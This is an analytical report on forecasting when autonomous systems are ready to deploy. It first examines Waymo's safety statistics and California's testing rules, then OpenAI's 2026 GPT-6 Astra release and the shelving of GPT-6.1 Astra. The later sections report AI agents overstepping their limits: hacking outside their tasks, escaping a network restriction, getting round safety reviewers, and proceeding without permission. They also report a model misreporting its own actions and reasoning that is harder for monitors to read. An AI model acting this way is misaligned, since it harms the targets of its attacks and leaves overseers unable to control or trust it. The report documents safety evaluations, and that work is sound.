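Consumer Watchdog, a campaign group, calculated from California's 2025 data that Amazon-owned Zoox drove 60,682 miles per disengagement, three times as many as Waymo. But Waymo was the company with a large commercial service in the state.

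Total test miles were no better as a guide to deployment. They fell from about 9.1 million in 2023 to 4.5 million in 2024, according to the California DMV's *Over 4 Million Test Miles Logged by Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders* (2025) and its report for the year before. Waymo's passenger service grew rapidly over roughly the same period.

California dropped disengagement reports in the rules it adopted on 28 April 2026 because the DMV concluded that the reports "did not provide meaningful safety insights". Companies must now report crashes, total mileage, hard braking during tests, and system failures that make a test driver take over. They must also report every time a driverless car stops in a traffic lane and a person has to drive it away or retrieve it.

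### Why testing cannot prove that a car is safe

Disengagements were a substitute for crashes and deaths, which are too rare for a company to measure in ordinary testing. *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a study for the research organisation RAND, calculated how much driving it would take to measure them directly.

American roads had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013, so the failure rate F is 1.09 × 10⁻⁸ per mile. By the rule of three, a fleet has to drive about 3/F miles, or 275 million, without a death to show with 95% confidence that its rate is no higher than F. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour covers 21.9 million miles a year and would need 12.5 years to drive that far.

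A single death raises the requirement to about 435 million miles, and two deaths raise it to about 578 million. Kalra and Paddock found that supporting more ambitious claims takes far more driving.

| What the company wants to show | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate no higher than the human rate, with no failures in testing | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
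| The failure rate to within 20%, if it equals the human rate | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| Rate below the human rate, if it is truly 20% lower | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

The last row comes from

n = λ × ((1.645 + 0.842)/(H − λ))²,

where H is the human rate and λ the driverless rate. The 1.645 limits the chance of wrongly declaring the cars safer to 5%, and the 0.842 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real improvement. Because the difference between the rates is squared, small improvements are very hard to prove. Showing a 5% reduction in deaths would take 215 billion miles.

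Kalra and Paddock concluded that companies could not prove before release that their cars' death rate was low enough. They recommended pilot projects, and regulations that change as evidence comes in. Waymo collected most of its evidence after release. By March 2026 its cars had driven about 220 million miles without a human driver, and at more than 4 million miles a week they would have passed 275 million by about July. A forecaster who treated 275 million miles as a condition for deployment would have predicted a date about six years too late, since Waymo opened its first public driverless service in 2020.

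Passing 275 million miles doesn't settle how the death rates compare either. Self-driving car companies had reported two deaths to the federal regulator since 2021, according to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026). If both involved Waymo cars, Waymo would need 578 million miles instead. Human drivers would average only 2.4 deaths over 220 million miles, so one death more or fewer changes the comparison a great deal.

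The RAND calculation uses no information about a car except its mileage. A co-author of a later paper on the problem objected to this in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a discussion on a mailing list for safety specialists, because nobody would build such a car without extensive precautions. The company therefore starts with some confidence in the design, and test miles add to it. The writer also accepted that the calculation's other main assumption, that conditions stay the same, is normally wrong. Waymo has changed both its software and the cities where it operates, so its early miles are weaker evidence about its present cars than the total suggests.

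California's permits require much less driving. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) sets a minimum of 50,000 test miles at each phase for ordinary cars. Even with no crashes, 50,000 miles would only show a crash rate below about one per 17,000 miles, whereas Kalra and Paddock put the human rate at one reported crash per 526,000 miles. The DMV also requires a safety case, a structured argument that the vehicle, its software and its operation are safe.

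### Waymo's crashes compared with those of human drivers

The most recent independent comparison is *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS). It compares about 50 million driverless miles between 2021 and 2024 with human driving in the same places and period. Waymo publishes its own comparison for all 220 million miles.

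The intervals in the table are based only on the number of Waymo crashes. They assume that crashes are independent and leave out any error in the human crash rates, so the true uncertainty is larger.

| Comparison | Type of crash | Waymo crashes | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IIHS | Serious enough that a person would report it to the police | 64 | 68% | 59–75% |
| Waymo | Serious injury or death | about 3 | 94% | 82–99% |
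| Waymo | Airbag deployed | about 67 | 82% | 77–86% |
| Waymo | Any injury | about 155 | 82% | 79–85% |

The crash counts for Waymo's own comparison are inferred from the reductions it reports. Waymo reports 94% fewer serious-injury crashes than expected, a reduction of 47, which implies about 50 expected crashes and three actual ones. EVwire gives 45 instead of 47 for the same update, which makes almost no difference. EVwire also reports 707 fewer injury crashes of all kinds than expected and 306 fewer airbag crashes.

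An earlier peer-reviewed study covered 56 million miles and found 85% fewer crashes with suspected serious injuries, according to eWeek's *Waymo's Safety Stats Are So Good*. The rise from 85% to 94% involves too few crashes to show that the cars became safer. At the later benchmark rate, it would mean roughly two serious crashes in the first 56 million miles and one in the next 164 million.

IIHS also found 81% fewer injury crashes, close to Waymo's own figure of 82%. Its results for reportable crashes varied by city, from 76% fewer in Phoenix to 35% fewer in San Francisco and 4% more in Austin, where the sample was small. A forecaster who had used the Phoenix result to predict San Francisco's would have expected fewer than half the crashes that occurred there.

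The main difficulty is counting the same kinds of crash for human drivers and Waymo. People don't report about half of all crashes, or a third of those with injuries, whereas Waymo has had to report even trivial contacts. In 45% of Waymo's reported crashes, the collision changed each vehicle's speed by less than 1 mile per hour, and Waymo acknowledges that there is no reliable human figure for comparison. IIHS therefore judged for each crash whether a reasonable person would have called the police. Those judgements could be wrong, but IIHS counted only 64 qualifying crashes, and Waymo would have needed about 200 to match the human rate.

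Phil Koopman, an engineer who specialises in self-driving car safety, warns in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* against comparing cars in low-risk conditions with human averages that include high-risk ones. IIHS and Waymo partly address this by using human rates from the areas where Waymo operates, though human drivers there may still travel on different roads and at different hours from Waymo's cars.

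Koopman also argues that a low average can hide a higher risk for particular groups of people, or negligent driving that the public would not accept. Waymo reports 93% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians and 86% fewer that injured cyclists, which addresses part of this concern. These figures don't show whether its cars sometimes behave in ways that would count as negligent in a human driver.

Hawkins reported in 2026 that some safety advocates call Waymo's data incomplete. The data gap is much larger for the industry as a whole. Waymo voluntarily discloses its driverless mileage, but other companies did not disclose theirs, so IIHS could not calculate their crash rates. California's new mileage requirement should fill part of this gap.

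The human crash rate is a useful readiness threshold for driverless cars because the evidence is strong enough to apply it. Waymo meets the threshold for reported crashes and injuries in the areas studied, but the data on deaths are still too sparse to tell.

### Forecasts of the launch date

In January 2016 Google aimed to release self-driving cars to the public by 2020, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Google's self-driving cars still need humans, says company report*. Waymo opened its service to the public in Phoenix in 2020. It expanded to San Francisco in 2022, Los Angeles in 2023 and, on a limited scale, Austin in 2024. The forecast was therefore right for one limited area, but wrong if it meant cars that could drive anywhere, which still do not exist.

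Observers disagreed about how close Google was. Fortune (2016) wrote that its crash record made it easy to believe that fleets were imminent, but that the disengagement report gave a clearer picture. Consumer Watchdog's *Autonomous Vehicles Not Ready for Deployment Without Drivers to Grab the Wheel* used such reports to argue against removing the driver. In early 2016 the disengagements were the better guide. The cars needed a person every 1,244 miles, which was too often for them to replace taxi drivers soon, and the Phoenix launch came more than four years later.

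Miles between disengagements were much less useful for predicting the date of deployment. Suppose a forecaster expected driverless service to begin once Waymo's cars drove about 526,000 miles between disengagements, the distance Americans drive per reported crash. The next table shows when Waymo would reach that distance, projecting its average growth since 2015 forward from different years.

| Last year of data | Average growth per year | Year the trend reaches 526,000 miles |
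|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 4.1-fold | 2019 |
| 2018 | 2.1-fold | 2023 |
| 2020 | 1.9-fold | 2024 |
| 2021 | 1.4-fold | 2034 |
| 2025 | 1.3-fold | 2037 |

The 2016 forecast was only a year too early for Phoenix because two errors cancelled out. Progress was far slower than the trend implied, but Waymo launched at about an eighteenth of the assumed threshold. Forecasts made with more data were less accurate. Google's target was more accurate than any of these forecasts, although a company can choose when and where to launch, which makes its target easier to meet.

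A threshold of 30,000 miles would have moved the forecast made in 2018 from 2023 to 2019. To choose that threshold in advance, the forecaster would have had to know how many disengagements would have ended in a crash. IIHS's count gives one reportable crash per 780,000 driverless miles, about 40 times Waymo's 2025 distance between disengagements. The ratio is rough because the two figures cover different years and places, but nobody could have calculated even a rough ratio before driverless cars had driven millions of miles.

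The date of deployment also depended on location. Waymo launched first in Arizona, but the disengagement reports covered only California. A forecaster who correctly predicted progress on San Francisco's streets could still have failed to predict a launch on easier streets elsewhere.

The disengagement reports also did not predict which company would last. Cruise's average miles per disengagement improved for years and was almost the same as Waymo's in 2020, but one severe crash and a dispute over disclosure mattered more. In October 2023, another driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car, which stopped and then dragged her 20 feet. The DMV withdrew Cruise's driverless permits after claims that the company had misrepresented the crash by pausing the video before the dragging. General Motors later stopped funding the service.

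Forecasts of growth after launch have also had problems. In 2025 eWeek predicted that Waymo would reach a million rides a week by early 2026, based on its growth from 10,000 in May 2023 to 250,000 in April 2025. The forecast was probably too high, though it was a reasonable extension of a trend in which rides doubled every five months. Waymo was driving just over 4 million miles a week in spring 2026, and in California only about half of its miles had carried passengers. At that share, a million rides would average about two passenger miles each.

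Another test is the robotaxi that Uber, Lucid and Nuro planned to launch in San Francisco in 2026. Nuro's cars drove 646 miles per disengagement in 2025, about a thirtieth of Waymo's figure and less than Nuro's own figure for 2024. A successful launch despite that record would further weaken the case for any fixed disengagement threshold.

### What carries over to other AI systems

Driving is a fixed task with a natural unit of exposure, because every mile is an opportunity to fail. A mile on a given road is also roughly comparable for a person and a machine. Office work done by an AI agent has no equivalent unit. A thousand short emails and a thousand company accounts count as the same number of tasks but offer very different opportunities for harm. Kalra and Paddock's calculation still works if the tasks are similar and independent, as they might be for refund requests at one shop.

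A human benchmark is harder to find outside driving. Governments and insurers have counted car crashes for decades, but researchers still needed elaborate corrections to compare driverless cars fairly with human drivers. Few companies keep comparable records of how often their staff send a wrong payment or delete a file by mistake. Without such records, forecasters can't use "safer than a person" as a readiness threshold.

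Waymo made its task easier by choosing where its cars would drive, and a company can do the same for an AI agent by restricting it to a few tools and small payments. A forecaster should therefore give separate dates for the first restricted use and for general use. Driverless taxis took two years to expand even from Phoenix to San Francisco.

Driverless cars still rely on some human support. California sets training standards for people who assist or drive the cars remotely, and its new reports will count cars that get stuck and need a person to drive or retrieve them. The reports won't count cases where advice lets a car continue by itself, so they won't show how much human help the service needs. Developers of office agents could similarly hide how much help their agents need if they counted every task completed with human advice as an unaided success.

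Stopping is usually safe for a driverless car in difficulty, but it can be unsafe when many cars stop together. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, Waymo cars stopped in the road because the traffic lights were out. In 2023, activists had deliberately made driverless cars stop by putting traffic cones on their bonnets. AI agents that share a model can also all stop or fail for the same reason, and an average failure rate per task does not measure how many will do so at once.

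The date of deployment also depends on permission. In California a robotaxi company needs approval from both the DMV and the Public Utilities Commission. Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026) notes that the 2026 rules left the Commission's requirements unchanged. A forecaster can read the permit conditions and follow the applications. For most language models, the developer decides when the evidence is good enough to deploy, and may replace the model within months. A chatbot that answers millions of queries a day accumulates evidence much faster than a taxi fleet, but much of that evidence concerns a model that will soon be out of use.

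## GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Astra: reliability tests and release decisions

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra with restrictions on 3 September 2026. On 28 September, it confirmed that it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, the successor it had planned to release in October.

### From the August pause to the shelved launch

In July, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Astra was not involved, but OpenAI paused some training, including some of Astra's, for two weeks while it improved how it isolated and monitored its training systems.

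After new test results, OpenAI wrote in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (7 August 2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity. This is the top level in the Preparedness Framework, which OpenAI uses to rate dangerous abilities. A model reaches it if it can either find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or plan and carry out a new kind of attack on well-protected targets when given only a general goal.

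OpenAI paused any work on Astra that did not meet its stricter safeguards until the work complied. It also held back larger training runs for future versions, and restarted the main one on 28 August. On 1 September it concluded that Astra had reached the Critical level. It released the model two days later, first to a limited set of organisations and then to paying customers, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Only a small group of trusted testers got the most powerful cybersecurity functions.

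Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* describes a later incident, on 20 September, in which an agent that was supposed to work offline got past a network restriction during training and reached a public chatbot. The agent was not GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI's monitoring system raised an alert after 15 minutes, and the company stopped the training run about two and a half hours later. It then paused training, testing and tool use with its most powerful models until it had further precautions in place.

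Three days after disclosing that incident, OpenAI confirmed that it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). It gave no new release date, according to Mediafax's *OpenAI abandonează GPT-6.1 Astra înainte de lansare*. The next day it launched dots, always-on agents that run on the older GPT-6 Astra.

### What the capability scores showed

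OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, lists scores of 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of very hard mathematics problems, and 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, which tests whether a model can figure out how unfamiliar interactive puzzles work. ARC Prize, which runs ARC-AGI-3, reports in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) that Astra scored 99.9% with software that included features OpenAI designed, but 62.7% with the standard software ARC Prize uses to compare models.

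Neither benchmark could have helped a forecaster predict that OpenAI would shelve GPT-6.1 Astra. Both measure whether a model can solve a problem, and OpenAI shelved the model because of actions it took without permission while solving problems. The scores of 98% and 99.9% also leave almost no room to measure improvement.

Cybersecurity scores were more relevant to the August delay, but they were hard to interpret. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether models can turn known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI suspected that models had seen some of those flaws in training, so it built a version from 20 flaws made public more recently. Astra scored 31.5% on that version. GPT-6 Sol, a cheaper model that OpenAI released in late September, scored 81.7% on the original test and 5.5% on the newer version. A forecaster with only the original scores would have thought the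 two models were much closer than they were.

### OpenAI's tests of authorised scope

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) justified the release partly by Astra's better record of staying within its authorised scope, which is what its user or developer has allowed it to do. The table shows the main results from the system card.

| What the model did | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Tried to get round a block by an automated safety reviewer | 5% | 0% |
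| Tried to get round a warning or access restriction | 64% | 19% |
| Attacked a planted target outside its assigned task | 55.4% | 0% |
| Followed improper instructions on a message board for agents | 52% | 0% |
| Caused an unintended outcome in simulated office work, with approval rules on | 8.0% | 3.0% |
| Received a severe flag in simulated coding work | 0.135% | 0.063% |

The planted-target test is based on the Hugging Face break-in. OpenAI took the hardest problems from a cybersecurity benchmark and hid a second answer in a nearby system that the model had no permission to attack. An agent that kept failing at the real problem could cheat by breaking into that system. Astra never tried to break in, and it solved the assigned problem legitimately in 1.3% of runs. OpenAI had not trained Astra on this test, but had penalised cheating and unauthorised actions in other tasks.

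For the last row, OpenAI replayed 54,218 past coding tasks from its own staff, using the simulation method described earlier for chat. A monitoring program looked for severe misbehaviour, such as deleting stored data without asking. It flagged Astra 34 times and GPT-5.6 Sol 73 times. If the flags are independent, the 95% interval for the reduction runs from about 30% to 70%. Astra's rate was still about one flag per 1,600 tasks, so a company that gave it 10,000 similar tasks a week could expect about six flags a week.

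Some of that reduction may come from how misbehaviour was measured. The monitor relied largely on the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before acting, and OpenAI found that Astra's reasoning reveals less about its misbehaviour than GPT-5.6 Sol's. The monitor could therefore raise fewer flags even if Astra misbehaved equally often. But in separate tests, OpenAI found that Astra's actions alone gave a monitor more information than GPT-5.6 Sol's did, so the effect may be small.

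Critics focused on these limits. eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra* objects that the model became more capable while its reasoning became harder to monitor. Socket, a software security company, accepts in *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* that Astra behaved better in OpenAI's tests, but not that it will reliably stay within scope elsewhere. Socket also notes that Astra received more flags than GPT-5.6 Sol for searching for passwords and other credentials. OpenAI largely agrees about the limits of its tests. On 9 September it added a statement to the system card that finding no failures does not establish reliability in other settings.

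OpenAI tested dots over longer periods of work by giving the agents a series of related tasks in which the permitted scope often changed without an explicit announcement. With five tasks between the first and the last, 8.6% of runs included a moderate violation, such as carrying information from one task into an unrelated one. With ten in between, 19.7% did. No run included a severe violation.

If every task carried the same risk, going from seven tasks in total to twelve would raise the figure from 8.6% to about 14%. The observed rate was higher, which suggests that the risk per task grew as work accumulated, whereas Hamilton found a falling hazard for ordinary failures. The difference may be due to chance, and it narrowed when OpenAI also set the amount of reasoning explicitly. Still, testing scope on single tasks could make an always-on agent look safer than it is.

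### UK AISI's simulated attacks

UK AISI designed its own scope test after models attacked real open-source projects. Security specialists call these supply-chain attacks because an attack on one project can spread to every product that includes its code.

In each run, the model faced a difficult cybersecurity challenge. Earlier attempts had failed, and internet access seemed to be on by accident. Nobody had asked the model to attack anything outside the challenge. The environment had no real network, and other language models wrote the responses to the model's actions.

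UK AISI published its test results for GPT-6 Astra on 28 September, the day OpenAI confirmed that it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra. The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026) reports that a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra completed an attack outside its scope in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The tests ran without one of the model's main safeguards, OpenAI's cyber classifiers, which detect and block dangerous cybersecurity work in the public product.

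Clearer instructions reduced out-of-scope behavior 30-fold in separate UK AISI tests reported in the system card. Astra went out of scope in 60 of 499 runs (12%) when the instructions did not mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more explicitly. The 12% rate is well below 29.2%, presumably because UK AISI used another version of the test or counted different actions.

In a sample of runs where violations were more likely, Astra always reasoned about what was in scope, so it did not simply overlook the limits. It often asked the user for permission, but sometimes went ahead after receiving only automated replies.

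The main doubt is whether Astra would do the same to a real target. Astra's reasoning often mentioned that the environment might be simulated, and sometimes correctly identified mistakes in the simulation. If Astra attacked only when it correctly believed the environment was simulated, the result would be much weaker evidence of danger. But other companies' models had wrongly described parts of real environments as simulated before acting outside their permitted scope, so a model's belief that it is in a simulation offers little protection. UK AISI began follow-up experiments on how much this belief affects Astra's actions.

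### Why two models do not make a trend

UK AISI and OpenAI both tested models by giving them a very hard cybersecurity problem and an opportunity to attack something outside their task. From GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra, the rate rose by a factor of 4.6 in UK AISI's test but fell from 55.4% to zero in OpenAI's planted-target test.

Greater skill could explain part of UK AISI's result. Suppose both models attempt an outside attack in 30% of runs. If GPT-5.6 Sol completes about a fifth of its attempts and Astra nearly all of them, the rates of completed attacks will be close to 6.3% and 29.2%, even though both models are equally willing to break the rules. The number of completed attacks matters most to the people attacked, but a forecaster predicting whether training will make models more obedient also needs the number of attempts.

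The measured rates also depend more on the test than on the model. GPT-5.6 Sol completed an outside attack in 6.3% of UK AISI's simulations and attacked the planted target in 55.4% of OpenAI's. In July, UK AISI had found that the model tried to cheat in 12.6% of cybersecurity tests, according to Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026). The highest of these rates is almost nine times the lowest, a larger difference than UK AISI found between the two models.

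Small changes to a test can shift its results. On 22 September, OpenAI published results from slightly updated versions of its scope tests. GPT-5.6 Sol's rate rose from 55.4% to 59.6% on the planted-target test and from 5% to 7.3% on the safety-reviewer test. OpenAI had created several of the tests only that summer, so there were no results from before then to extrapolate from.

Extending UK AISI's two figures in a straight line would predict a rate of 52% for the next model, or 72% with the line fitted to the logits. Extending the fall in OpenAI's severe flags would instead predict about 16 flags for the next model in the same simulation, roughly half of Astra's 34. GPT-6.1 Astra turned out to be worse than its predecessor at staying within scope, so the forecast from UK AISI's figures was right about the direction of change. But a random guess would have had an even chance of getting the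 direction right, and OpenAI has not said how GPT-6.1 Astra performs on UK AISI's test.

### Too capable or too unreliable

OpenAI delayed GPT-6 Astra because it was too capable, and shelved GPT-6.1 Astra because it misbehaved. The delay was brief, and GPT-6 Astra came out 27 days after OpenAI warned that the model might have reached the Critical level. OpenAI did not have to make it less capable, because the company's rules allow release if safeguards reduce the risk enough. It could also restrict the most dangerous functions to trusted testers and sell the rest.

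Restricting access would have helped less with GPT-6.1 Astra, because its failures could affect legitimate customers. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told The Wall Street Journal that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within scope and telling users what it had done. It sometimes continued without asking for permission or used outside tools when this could be unsafe. In some tests it did not accurately disclose its actions, which would make its other failures harder for users to notice.

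OpenAI could have required approval for more of GPT-6.1 Astra's actions, as it had done to reduce GPT-5.6 Sol's unauthorised transactions. But it had designed GPT-6.1 Astra to handle complex tasks with less human help, and frequent approvals would have removed much of that advantage. Approval is also less useful if the agent misreports what it has done.

Jain described a trade-off between safety and persistence. GPT-6.1 Astra was better at finishing difficult tasks instead of giving up, but the same persistence can lead an agent to work around a restriction. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that the model was more capable at complex tasks and that OpenAI planned to investigate the cause of the regression while continuing to refine the model. A change in training may therefore raise a benchmark score and lower reliability. In that case, a forecaster who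 predicted an earlier release from the higher score would be wrong about the direction of the effect.

The two kinds of problem partly overlapped in August. OpenAI's safeguards for a Critical model have to stop criminals from misusing it and stop the model from taking unauthorised actions by itself. As models become more capable, a scope violation that would once have been a nuisance can become a serious attack, so they have to be more reliable for the same use.

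### Standards that OpenAI did not publish

OpenAI has published a definition of the Critical level, although applying it requires judgement about words such as "many" and "hardened". The company has not published a pass mark for its scope or deception tests, or GPT-6.1 Astra's scores on them, so outsiders can't tell how far the model fell short of the standard.

The earlier releases give some idea of what failure rates OpenAI accepts, at least together with its other safeguards. It released GPT-6 Astra even though the model tried to get round a warning or restriction in 19% of runs in a test of mainly low-stakes situations. It launched dots with a 19.7% rate of moderate violations in the longer series of tasks.

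OpenAI had released GPT-5.6 Sol earlier that year, and its results were much worse than GPT-6 Astra's on most of the tests. If GPT-6.1 Astra's results were between the two, OpenAI rejected a model more reliable than one it had recently released, which would mean it had raised its standard or was comparing each model with its predecessor. If the results were worse than GPT-5.6 Sol's, a fixed standard could explain the decision. The published information fits all of these possibilities, which imply different forecasts for the next model.

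Another undisclosed limit may affect future releases. OpenAI says it will not let its ability to monitor models decline further beyond a certain point unless it finds new ways to show that they behave well in unfamiliar situations. Among reasoning passages of similar length, Astra shaped its written reasoning as instructed in 60.9% of cases, compared with 16.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Forecasters can see that this ability is growing, but they cannot tell how much growth would stop a release because OpenAI has not said where the limit is.

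Competition may also affect the standard. OpenAI confirmed the decision the day before its developer conference, where it has presented products before, so it passed up an obvious commercial opportunity. It gave up little, however, because GPT-6 Astra was less than four weeks old and OpenAI had other products to sell. The heads of OpenAI and Anthropic had also called for slower AI development that month. If a competitor had just released a much better model, OpenAI might have decided differently, and nobody outside the company could have told whether it had lowered its standard, because it had not published one.

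### What a forecaster could have known

The August delay was partly foreseeable. A forecaster could reasonably have expected stricter controls and a slower release, though not a particular date. By late July the Hugging Face break-in was public, and UK AISI had found that every model it tested sometimes tried to cheat on cybersecurity tests. On 4 August UK AISI disclosed 19 unsanctioned actions by GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Mythos 5 during testing, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026). OpenAI had also treated its models as one level below Critical since February.

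There was much less public evidence about GPT-6.1 Astra before 28 September. OpenAI's scope tests suggested that its models were becoming more obedient. UK AISI's 12% result and Astra's less revealing reasoning were reasons for caution, but both concerned GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI had released anyway. After the incident of 20 September, OpenAI paused testing and tool use with its best models. This made a delay more likely, because the pause would make it hard to prepare a new model for launch. News of the pause became public only three days before the news that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra.

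A forecaster could have handled this uncertainty by estimating separately when a model would reach a given ability and how likely its developer was to release it. By late September OpenAI had a model that was reportedly better than GPT-6 Astra at complex tasks, but the public could not use it. A question about when any system will first have an ability may therefore resolve earlier than one about when customers can use it, if the developer discloses its internal results. Scope tests are relevant to the release estimate, but a forecaster also has to estimate where the company will set its standard and whether the company will change it.
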